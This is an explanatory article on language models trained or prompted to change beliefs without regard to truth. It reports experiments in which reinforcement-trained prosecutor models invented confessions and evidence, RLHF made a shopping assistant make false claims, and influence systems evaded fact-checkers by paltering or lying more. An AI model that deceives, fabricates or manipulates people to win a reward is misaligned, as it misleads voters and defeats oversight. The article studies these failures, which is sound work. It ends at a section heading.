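# AI systems optimised for political influence rather than accuracy, and their effects on elections and public trust

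## What it means to optimise for influence, and how this differs from hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and most people know them as assistants that answer questions. A political campaign, company or government can also use a model to influence people. A system used this way has an *influence objective*, a goal set by training or by instruction that scores the system by how far it changes beliefs, votes or actions. If the truth of its statements does not count towards the score, improving the system against that goal is *truth-indifferent optimisation*. The statements may still be true, and often are, but the goal does not require them to be.

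Suppose a candidate for governor publishes a tax plan that would cost a typical household $300 more a year, and a voter asks a chatbot what they would pay. An ordinary assistant, set up to answer questions, gets the number wrong and replies $900. A chatbot run by the rival campaign and instructed to win the vote replies $2,400, a number that appears in no document. Another of the rival's chatbots uses only true figures and replies that households will pay up to $11,000 more. Only a few hundred very rich families would pay that much, so the figure doesn't help this voter estimate their own bill.

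In each case the voter is left with a false belief about the cost, and no one could tell the cases apart by surveying the voter's beliefs. But the causes differ, and so do the possible remedies.

### How developers train a model, and where an influence goal can enter

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. Typically, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to build a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how good a reply is by some measure. In *reinforcement learning*, the main model generates many replies, and the training procedure adjusts it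 towards those that score highest. When the scores come from people's preferences, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The easiest way to give a model an influence goal is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes before a conversation starts and that the user normally doesn't see. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal this way, without retraining it. In one condition, the prompt included instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, it contained only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation.

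An operator can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its replies. The software drafts several replies to each message, uses a reward model to predict how far each one will move the voter's opinion, and sends the one with the highest score, even if that is the draft with the invented $2,400.

Reinforcement learning goes deeper, because it changes the model itself. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to play a prosecutor arguing before a juror, played by another model. They write the persuasive success of a conversation as

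J = μ_T − μ_0

where μ_0 is the probability that the juror gives to the prosecutor's conclusion at the start and μ_T the probability after the last round. A juror who moves from 0.1 to 0.6 earns the prosecutor 0.5, whether the testimony that did it came from the case record or from nowhere. (The actual reward adds a small bonus for correct formatting.) The formula has no term for truth.

### Why hallucination needs no such goal

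The assistant could have made its $900 error without anyone trying to influence the voter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to both stages of training. For pretraining, they relate generating text to the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that generates text can also sort statements, by counting as valid those it rates probable enough, so a model that sorts badly must also produce false statements. They prove that a base model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its sorting error rate, even when the training text contains no mistakes.

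A model can't infer some facts from patterns in its training text because nothing else in the text predicts them. Birthdays are the standard example. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often. A minor candidate's tax figure that one local newspaper printed once is much like an obscure birthday.

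Post-training often fails to teach a model to admit ignorance, because most of the tests on which developers compete give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the same guess has an expected score of −8, so the model does better by abstaining.

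Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond that a program never hallucinates if it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". The two results seem compatible, since the program avoids hallucinating by declining to answer nearly every question. Neither explanation involves trying to persuade an audience.

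### Telling an error from an invention

*Hallucination* here means a false or unsupported statement that a language model produces without representing it as false. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on what the word means, and reports that most papers give a single error rate without separating types of error. Such a rate would count the assistant's $900 and the campaign's $2,400 as the same kind of mistake.

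*Deception* means presenting as true a claim that the system, when asked directly, identifies as false or unsupported. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for misleading output with or without a goal behind it. A *fabrication* is an invented claim or piece of evidence, whether it comes from deception or hallucination, so the $2,400 figure is a fabrication whichever produced it. *Paltering* is misleading someone with statements that are each true, as with the $11,000 figure.

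Checking the replies against the published plan shows that the $900 and $2,400 figures are false and finds no error in the $11,000. To find out whether the model believed what it said, an investigator has to question it outside the sales pitch. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *The MASK Benchmark*. It first elicits the model's belief, then pressures the model to lie and looks for a contradiction. It contains over 1,500 examples, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), and one category tests whether the model will make up statistics. Wei and colleagues put a similar direct question to their trained prosecutors and found both deception and hallucination behind the fabrications.

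A model's answer to a neutral question is only more output and may change with the wording, so patterns across many conversations also matter. If an investigator asks the assistant the same question ten times, a guessed figure should vary. If the investigator gives the campaign system a client on the opposing side, its figure should switch from alarming to reassuring. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is harder to detect than guessing or slanting a figure, because the investigator needs to know which facts the system had and left out.

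Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, knew what information their model had because they controlled the setting. The model acted as a shopping assistant, and the researchers chose what it could see about each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small and now old model, before and after RLHF training for immediate user satisfaction. When the model's information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that its claims had become less closely tied to its beliefs, and that it had not become much more confused about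 the facts.

The experiment concerned customer satisfaction, not political persuasion, and a campaign in 2026 could choose from far stronger models. Still, it is a clear case of false claims increasing without a matching increase in the model's ignorance. One would look for the same pattern in the system that replied $2,400.

### Frankfurt's bullshit, and whether it fits language models

Much of the vocabulary for this topic comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* appeared in 1986. In Frankfurt's account, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the central passage, where Frankfurt allows that the bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts but must deceive them about "his enterprise" by passing for someone who is trying to get things right.

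In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT better than "hallucination" does. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out their distinction between soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, and hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. The three philosophers hold that language models produce at least the soft kind, because a model either has no intentions, and so does not intend to convey truths, or has intentions that its design directs at producing convincing text.

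Fisher (2024) objects that a program without a mind may not say anything, just as wind whistling through trees does not say "shhh", in which case it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher instead proposes a definition based on procedure, under which a system bullshits mindlessly when it answers a factual question with content it has not assessed for truth or falsity. By this definition, a model that checks its drafts against an outside source is not bullshitting, even if the source is poor.

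Gunkel and Coghlan, whose objections Wyatt reports, would judge the output rather than the speaker's attitude. They point out that models tuned for correctness do appear to track the truth, and that calling a program indifferent to truth treats it as a person. They add that the original account condemns a useful, accurate answer along with a made-up citation. Wyatt builds on this by defining bullshit as an assertion that is offered as a contribution to some inquiry but furthers none of that inquiry's aims. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also rejects the Frankfurtian critique, as incoherent in its broader aims, but holds that the earlier replies only partly answer it on its own terms.

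In the tax example, which chatbots count as bullshitting depends on the definition used. For Hicks, Humphries and Slater, all three do, and the assistant would even if it had correctly replied $300. The selective campaign system is not bullshitting by Fisher's test if it verifies each figure before using it, but it is by Wyatt's definition, because the voter wanted to know their own bill and the $11,000 figure does not help with that.

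In the summary of Frankfurt that Fisher uses, the bullshitter is indifferent both to the truth and to what the audience believes, like a politician who praises a town's people without caring whether anyone is convinced. This is another mismatch with a campaign system, which is scored entirely on what the audience believes. Liang and colleagues read Frankfurt as describing talk that aims to manipulate beliefs with disregard for truth, which fits a campaign system much better.

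They also turn the idea into a number, the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability that a model assigns to a statement and whether the model asserts it. An honest but mistaken model scores near 0 on the index, because it asserts what it rates as probable. A consistent liar also scores near 0, with r close to −1. A score near 1 means that the model's assertions and beliefs are uncorrelated. In the shopping experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after training. But a system that palters perfectly, misleading people using only statements it rates as true, would also score near 0, so the index should be used with other measures. Liang and colleagues count paltering separately.

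Truth-indifferent optimisation uses a scoring rule that does not reward truth as such. Inspecting the rule is enough to establish this, without settling whether a model can itself be indifferent. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that ordinary RLHF fits this description because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone. That goes too far as a claim about assistants in general. Raters can mark down falsehoods they notice, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this sort of training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. An influence objective keeps only a weak version of that check, in which a falsehood lowers the system's score if the voter sees through it.

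### Persuasion, manipulation and honest influence

Trying to change someone's mind is not wrong in itself. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and classify it by how it works. *Rational persuasion* is open about its goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and works only if these hold up to the person's own scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The researchers treat deception as a special case of manipulation. By these definitions, the selective system manipulates people just as the inventing one does, even though it says nothing false.

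A campaign could instead run a chatbot that names its sponsor, gives the $300 figure with a link to the plan, and then argues that the schools are not worth the money. That system also has an influence objective, but it may leave the voter better informed. Outside politics, Wei and colleagues point to models that encourage charitable giving or keep people engaged with wellness programmes. The problem is that an influence objective rewards honest and dishonest methods equally when they produce the same change of mind. Finding out which methods a system ends up using requires experiments.

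King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's public summary of the same research, draws a slightly different line between beneficial persuasion, which helps people make choices in their own interest, and manipulation, which tricks them into harmful ones. This distinction works tolerably for medical questions but is hard to apply to elections, because no one can say which vote serves a voter's interest without taking a side. A definition based on process avoids this problem, because one can ask whether the voter received relevant facts without first deciding how they should vote.

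### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers mostly use randomised experiments to test whether a conversation changed people's minds. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, are broadly typical. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after being randomly assigned to talk to a model with manipulative instructions, talk to a model with only the covert goal, or read information cards with no AI involved. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the difference between them at the end estimates the conversation's effect.

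Researchers usually report that gap in *percentage points*, which here are points on the 0 to 100 scale. If average support for the tax plan falls from 50 to 44 among people who chatted and from 50 to 48 among those who read cards, the effect of the chat is 4 percentage points. That average can come from many people shifting slightly or a few shifting a lot, and a 4-point change in agreement doesn't mean a 4-point change in votes.

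The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. In these studies, that group read cards which, like the chatbot, favoured one option. The result is therefore the effect a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, and a comparison with people who read nothing could give a larger figure.

### Which way the falsehoods point

When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. If an assistant's errors about a tax plan are scattered in the same way, some voters will overestimate the plan's cost and others will underestimate it. All of these voters are misinformed, but their mistakes partly cancel out across the electorate.

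Hallucinated errors can also lean in one direction. When the same researchers asked several models how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the wrong answers they report ranged from 2 to 7, all above the correct count of 1. Models can also repeat errors that are common in their training text, which may well lean one way on a political subject. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their judgements can tilt a model towards whatever the person asking already thinks. But these leanings are not tied to the interests of whoever runs the system. They also tend to diminish as models improve. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the count right.

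The campaign systems' falsehoods all push in the same direction, so their effects add up across conversations. There is also less reason to expect better models to produce fewer of them. Ren and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on accuracy but were no more honest under pressure. They tested models from early 2025 and applied the pressure through prompts, so the finding makes it plausible, but does not establish, that a trained campaign system would keep producing falsehoods as models improve. The selective system's problem can be expected to persist even without an experiment, since a better-informed model has more true figures to choose from.

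The remedies differ too. Search tools, better data and credit for saying "I don't know" can help with errors like the assistant's $900. Preventing the $2,400 claim requires changing the system's goal or adding a *truth constraint*, an instruction or training rule that allows a persuader to use only accurate claims. A truth constraint that checks claims one at a time would still allow the $11,000 figure.

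## What theory predicts when truth is missing from the goal

The measure that Wei and colleagues used, final belief minus initial belief, scores a conversation that has already taken place. Truth-indifferent optimisation applies the same measure to the choice of what to say. Among all the messages m that it could send a voter, the system looks for the one that achieves

max over m of [ μ_T(m) − μ_0 ]

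The audience's starting belief is the same whichever message the system sends, so the highest-scoring message is the one that leaves their final belief highest, whether or not the message is true.

### Three messages and two penalties

Suppose the rival campaign's system has three drafts, all arguing that the tax plan is too expensive. The honest draft gives the $300 figure and argues that the schools aren't worth it. The paltering draft uses the true but irrelevant $11,000, and the fabricated draft uses the invented $2,400. Suppose, for illustration, that they would raise the voter's agreement by 6, 9 and 10 percentage points respectively. The theory doesn't require fabrication to persuade best. If the honest draft raised agreement by 11 points, the system would select it under the same objective.

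| Scoring rule | Honest | Paltering | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change only | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Minus 3 for a false claim | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Minus a further 4 for a false conclusion | 6 | 5 | 3 |

If drafts are scored only on belief change, the system sends the fabrication, which scores one point higher than the next-best draft. If the developers subtract 3 points for any false claim, the paltering draft scores highest because it contains none, but the voter still believes that the plan will cost them a fortune. The honest draft scores highest only when the developers also subtract 4 points for leaving the voter with a false conclusion.

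So claim-by-claim fact-checking doesn't remove the incentive to mislead, even with heavier penalties. With a penalty of 300 points for false claims, paltering would still score 9 and honesty 6. A penalty of more than 4 points for false conclusions could remove the incentive on its own, but it would be harder to apply, because the checker would have to find out what the voter now believes rather than compare a sentence with a document. For a conclusion such as "this plan is bad for the state", there may also be no agreed fact to compare it with.

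Imperfect checking weakens even the narrower penalty. If a checker catches one false claim in four, a 3-point penalty lowers the fabrication's score by 0.75 points on average, to 9.25, which is again the highest score.

Wei and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their simulated prosecutors. They subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic an auditing model found in a conversation, on a scale where belief runs from 0 to 1. The forbidden tactics included distorting real evidence as well as inventing it, so the penalty covered some of what a claim checker would miss. However, it reduced coercive tactics more than distortive ones.

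People seem to respond to the drawbacks of lying in much the same way. In an experiment reported in *Deceptive Communication*, participants with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth.

### Goodhart's law and influence

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Machine learning researchers use the term *reward hacking* for a closely related failure, in which a system optimises a stand-in for a goal and does worse on the goal itself.

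For messages that people ordinarily write, belief change may be a decent proxy for the quality of an argument, since good evidence tends to persuade. But suppose a developer generates ten thousand drafts and keeps the one that changes beliefs the most. That draft could have scored highest because of sound evidence, or because of anything else that moves people, such as false precision or an alarming number. The more drafts the developer generates, the more likely it is that one will score well for a bad reason.

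Whether this counts as a malfunction depends on what the operator wanted. If a health charity wants people to understand vaccines and uses belief change as a convenient measure, a chatbot that invents statistics fails by the charity's own standards. The same behaviour isn't in itself a failure for a campaign that wants only votes. The campaign's problem is that a reward model's forecast may not match how real voters react, and what voters tell a chatbot may not match what they do on election day. For example, a system might learn to elicit polite agreement that soon fades. The campaign has a strong reason to fix that, but the fix need not make the system more honest.

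Human persuaders also have a restraint that the formula lacks. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had people record truthful and false video messages about news events. The senders wrongly expected their truthful messages to be more believable. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade, even though the experiment rewarded lying, but most lied when they had a different task. Training on measured belief change would tend to remove this useful mistake, because the scores would show which messages worked.

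### Persuading someone who knows the rule

The voter in the three-message example moves by a fixed number of points, whatever they know about the speaker. Economists usually assume a much warier listener, who knows what the speaker wants and revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can gain by trying to persuade even this listener.

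Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, initially believes the probability of guilt is 0.3, and convicts if it reaches 0.5. Of 100 such defendants, 30 would be guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty.

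The prosecutor can do better with a less thorough investigation. Suppose it returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for three-sevenths of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30, and returns "innocent" for the other 40. After a "guilty" result, the judge's probability of guilt is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent. The judge knows this, and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still can't do better by ignoring the findings.

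No other design could secure more convictions. A rational listener's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief held beforehand, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so the share of convictions can't exceed 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

The result depends on *commitment*, which means that the prosecutor chooses the investigation in advance, the judge sees how it works, and the prosecutor reports whatever comes out. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where something like this holds, such as the legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and drug trials whose designs researchers must register before they begin. They also prove that a sender without commitment can gain no more from a rational listener, so 60% is the upper limit.

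A system scored on belief change would average zero over the 100 defendants, because the judge's average belief is 0.3 both before and after the investigation. Yet convictions rise from 0 to 60. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, makes the general point that no sender can systematically raise a rational receiver's average belief, and that commitment helps the sender mainly when the receiver's choice has a threshold, as a vote does. A system scored on votes would therefore have reason to concentrate on people near their threshold and stop once they had crossed it. Little adds that the sender needs a good idea of where the receiver starts and where the threshold lies. A chatbot can ask each voter about this, whereas television advertisers can only estimate it for a crowd.

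In this model, fact-checking may not reduce the number of lies that go undetected. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) lets the receiver detect lies with some probability, and finds that a committed sender responds by lying more. In the prosecutor example, suppose a checker exposes a quarter of false "guilty" reports. The prosecutor can commit to making 40 false reports instead of 30. The checker catches 10, the other 30 get through, and the judge still convicts 60 people. This stops working when the checker catches more than four-sevenths of the lies, because then even lying about all 70 innocent defendants would leave fewer than 30 false reports undetected. Consistent with this, the abstract of an earlier version of the paper reports that sufficiently accurate detection hurts the sender and helps the receiver.

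Samad tested a similar prediction in the laboratory, and it failed. Human senders did not lie more often when a device flagged some of their false messages, which Samad attributes to an aversion to lying. A trained system might have a similar aversion left over from honesty training, but nothing in an influence objective would preserve it, so the theory could describe optimised software better than it describes people.

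### When talk is cheap

Without commitment, the prosecutor can say "guilty" whatever the investigation finds. Economists call communication *cheap talk* when messages cost nothing to send and bind no one, and the sender can say the same things whatever the facts are. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a biased expert reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

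Suppose an adviser knows what share of a budget a project deserves, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, and always wants it to get 0.1 more. The listener can't rely on a precise figure, knowing that the adviser would inflate it. But the adviser can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the listener then allocates the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true share is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so an adviser on either side of the cutoff gains nothing by misreporting. By the formula that Wolitzky (2024) derives for this case in *Lecture 4*, a bias of 0.1 allows only these two ranges, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows the adviser to convey no information at all.

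A campaign's goal is even less tied to the truth, because it wants the same vote whatever the truth is. Likewise, if a phrase made the judge more likely to convict, a prosecutor who always wants a conviction would use it in every case, so it would carry no information about guilt. A judge who understands this ignores the prosecutor and acquits all 100 defendants.

A sender whose goal leaves out truth can still be believed when it has more than one thing to offer. In Wolitzky's example, taken from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so the buyer can believe a statement about which would suit them better, and that statement raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A campaign chatbot might similarly be trustworthy on which of its candidate's policies would help a voter most, but worthless as a guide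 to whether the candidate is any good. Wolitzky questions how robust these results are, since a small preference for selling one product over the other could determine what the seller says instead.

*Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) treats a bullshitter as a sender who doesn't know the truth. It shows that uncertainty about whether the sender knows anything can make the receiver better off, which counts against assuming that bullshit is always worse than lying. The result applies less well to a campaign system that has the tax plan in its files and selects from it.

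A credulous judge takes each message at face value, so the prosecutor says "certainly guilty" every time and gets 100 convictions, compared with at most 60 from a rational judge. In this model, only the sender's own limits protect a credulous listener.

Real audiences are presumably a mix of sophisticated and credulous listeners. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies that case and finds that the sender exaggerates, sophisticated listeners discount the exaggeration and work out the truth, and credulous ones are left with false beliefs. The sender can still bring the average response to exactly the level it wants. Suppose the true tax bill is $300, the campaign wants voters' average estimate to be $400, and one voter in five is credulous. The campaign has to state $800, because 0.2 × 800 + 0.8 × 300 = 400. If only one voter in ten is credulous, it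 has to state $1,300. Fewer people believe the larger lie, but each of them is further from the truth. A system scored only on raising the estimate, with no target level, would have no reason to stop at $1,300.

### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

Perhaps none of this matters much if each campaign has its own system, so that voters hear the case both for and against the tax plan. That view combines two separate hopes, that the effects on votes will cancel out and that the debate will bring out the truth.

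Two opposing systems cancel out each other's effect on the vote only if they are equally persuasive and reach equal numbers of voters. If each moves a listener 4 points towards its own side, but one talks to 60% of voters and the other to 30%, the net shift across the electorate is 0.6 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. Even if the effects cancelled exactly, voters could be left with one invented figure from each side and no idea what their own bill would be.

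Milgrom and Roberts (1986) give the classic analysis of the second hope in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They assume that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but not fake one. A sophisticated listener who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not even need competition. Little explains why for a single sender, whose silence leads the listener to infer bad news. Suppose the news could be anywhere from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent), all equally likely, and the sender reveals it only when it is above 0.5. Undisclosed news then averages 0.25, so a sender whose news is 0.4 would rather reveal it. As such senders disclose, the average for undisclosed news falls further, and the process continues until every sender has a reason to disclose.

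A wary voter would ask why a chatbot that has the figure for the typical bill under the tax plan keeps citing $11,000, but only if the voter knows that a typical figure exists and that the chatbot has it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition doesn't generally make up for a listener's lack of sophistication or information, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since any fact that hurts one side helps the other. Here, the plan's supporters would supply the $300 figure. If both candidates had taken money from the same donor, however, neither would have a reason to make their system mention the donations.

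These results depend mainly on how verifiable the senders' claims are. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, compares three cases in which two fully informed senders, such as election candidates, want opposite things. The listener learns nothing if lying carries no penalty, and everything if lying is impossible. When lying is possible but the penalty grows as a report strays further from the truth, Vaccari finds that each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. A listener who hears conflicting recommendations knows that at least one sender is misreporting, but can't always tell which.

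In Vaccari's model, when the senders are evenly matched, the listener does best to follow whichever one makes the more extreme report, and if the penalty for lying rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie, large misrepresentations are more likely than small ones. Penalising lies therefore needn't produce a debate full of mild exaggerations. More encouragingly, raising one sender's penalty for lying makes the other's reports more informative too. A truth constraint on one campaign's chatbot might so improve what voters hear from its unregulated rival, although this depends on voters interpreting both sides as shrewdly as the model's listener does.

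### A voter talking to a chatbot

A system prompt doesn't resolve Little's doubt that campaigns can commit to avoiding exaggeration when it would help them win. Commitment seems easier with software than with a politician, because the campaign fixes the prompt in advance and the model applies much the same instructions to every voter, but staff can rewrite the prompt overnight. More importantly, Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the investigation works. A voter would need a published prompt, or an auditor they trusted, to be in a comparable position.

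Cheap talk requires less. The voter only has to know that the chatbot is always trying to win their vote, and a visible campaign label might be enough for that. If the chatbot passes for an ordinary assistant, though, the voter will probably interpret it as they would an ordinary assistant, which usually does try to answer the question. A voter who is mistaken about who is talking can end up in the position of the credulous judge without being foolish. Little expects credulity to play a limited part in campaigns, because people commonly assume that politicians will do whatever they can to win votes. That assumption doesn't protect people who don't realise they are dealing with a campaign, and voters who can't tell campaign chatbots from ordinary assistants may come to discount both.

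Some political claims are easier to check than others. Anyone can look up the $300 in the published plan, but no one can check before the election whether the tax will drive employers out of the state. A chatbot can also produce checkable claims faster than a voter can look them up. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and most political conversation falls between them. Reputation can give a newspaper that needs readers next year another reason not to lie, but it matters little to an operator who can replace an anonymous account in an afternoon.

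These theories mostly describe a single message to a listener with fixed expectations, whereas a chatbot can adjust to every reply. Still, the case of a mixed audience hearing partly checkable claims seems the closest match. Pure cheap talk with rational voters fits worst because it predicts no persuasion, while Little cites credible studies finding small to moderate effects from television advertising, mail and phone calls.

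### Predictions that experiments can check

None of these models gives the size of an effect, but they do lead to predictions that could fail:

- Training on belief change alone should increase fabrication wherever invented claims move listeners more than what the model would otherwise have said. The training runs by Wei and colleagues bear this out with a simulated juror. If accurate messages persuade people best, the same training should make a system more accurate.
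- Penalising only false claims should make individual statements more accurate without an equal improvement in what listeners believe. Testing this means asking people factual questions after the conversation, as well as checking the transcript.
- If a checker catches only a small share of falsehoods, a system that has adapted to it should produce more of them. Samad's participants didn't do this, so it would be informative to see whether software does.
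- Telling people who runs the chatbot and what it wants should reduce its effect, at least for claims they can't check. If the effect hardly changes, either people aren't discounting the source or the arguments persuade on their merits.
- Over many issues, with the system arguing each side equally often, listeners who correctly anticipate its selection of evidence should not move towards its assigned side on average. A consistent shift would mean that they are failing to allow for that selection, or that its arguments are stronger than they expected.
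- Hearing two opposed systems should improve people's knowledge more on facts they can verify than on claims they can't, and least on facts that both sides would prefer to leave out.

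## What happens to honesty when a model is trained to change beliefs

Wei and colleagues used criminal trials to test whether training on belief change alone makes a model fabricate more. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so any new witness, document or date in the prosecutor's speech was an invention. Fabrication is hard to check in ordinary political argument because a model arguing about taxes can draw on anything in its training text, and someone then has to work out which claims it made up.

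### Prosecutors trained on old trials

The trials took place at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had already split the transcripts into separate items of evidence. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of these cases and kept another 100 for testing.

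Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger model played the juror. The prosecutor received all the evidence, including any that helped the defendant, while the juror received only the background of the case and whatever the prosecutor included in its speeches. After each of the prosecutor's three speeches, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5, and a stubborn juror started at 0.1 with instructions to discount anything short of overwhelming evidence.

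Over 100 steps, reinforcement learning pushed each prosecutor towards the speeches that moved the juror furthest. Against the stubborn juror, Qwen3-4B began with an average belief shift of 0.49 and Qwen3-8B with one of 0.37. Both ended at 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Fabricated claims rose over the same steps from about one per game to more than six, even though the standard prompt told the prosecutors, "Be honest about what you present."

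One case concerns two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained Qwen3-4B used real evidence, though it stretched some of it, and the juror went to 0.45 and voted to acquit. In its written reasoning, the model then identified a confession as what the juror was missing, and its next speech supplied one, a handwritten note reading "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The speech also described a surveillance video from a public house, although the trial was held no later than 1913.

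In a forgery case, the juror's belief in Qwen3-8B's side was already at 0.92 before the last round, but the model still invented a forensic document examiner, bank records and a recorded confession. It was rewarded for raising the juror's belief further, and the reward did not penalise fabrication.

Qwen3-4B fabricated in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. Fabrication also spread to two tasks that the models had not trained on, in which they played a house seller and a nutritionist. The larger Qwen3-14B followed a similar pattern on the trials.

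These numbers are a poor guide to real audiences because the juror's instructions warned that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but added that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." So the juror reasoned as if it were in the setting that Milgrom and Roberts studied, where a party can withhold a fact but can't fake one, while the prosecutor was free to fake anything. This strongly favoured fabrication. The experiment shows that a model can discover a listener's credulity and exploit it without being told to, but it doesn't measure how well invented evidence works on a listener who is able to doubt it.

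### Which tactics earned the reward

The rise in fabrication doesn't show that the reward favoured dishonesty, since honest tactics might have been rewarded equally well. To test this, Wei and colleagues had both models argue the test cases under many prompts, most of which allowed only one persuasion strategy from a list of 42. They counted 31 as legitimate, such as logical appeals and citing experts, and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, for instance by inventing evidence or misreporting real evidence. The other seven are coercive, such as telling the juror what probability to report.

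An auditing model recorded which strategies appeared in each of 8,800 conversations. Comparing raw averages would have been misleading, because some cases are easy to win and some prompts make a model more persuasive whatever tactic it uses. The researchers therefore adjusted the juror's final belief in each conversation:

ỹ = y − α − β

Here y is the final belief, α is the average effect of that combination of prompt and model, and β is the average effect of that case. They adjusted each strategy's use in the same way, then correlated it with the adjusted belief. A positive correlation means that jurors were more convinced after conversations using the strategy than expected for that case and prompt.

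Misrepresentation, coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's belief. Logical appeals and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point) were also positively correlated with it. Honest argument therefore earned reward too, but the scoring rule could not favour it over deception.

Wei and colleagues suggest that training amplified the dishonest tactics so much because optimisation favours whichever rewarding behaviour is easiest to find. That seems plausible, since an invented confession helps in any trial, while a good inference has to be worked out from each new list of evidence. But these are correlations from one model's reactions, so they can't establish that explanation.

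### Whether the model knows it is inventing

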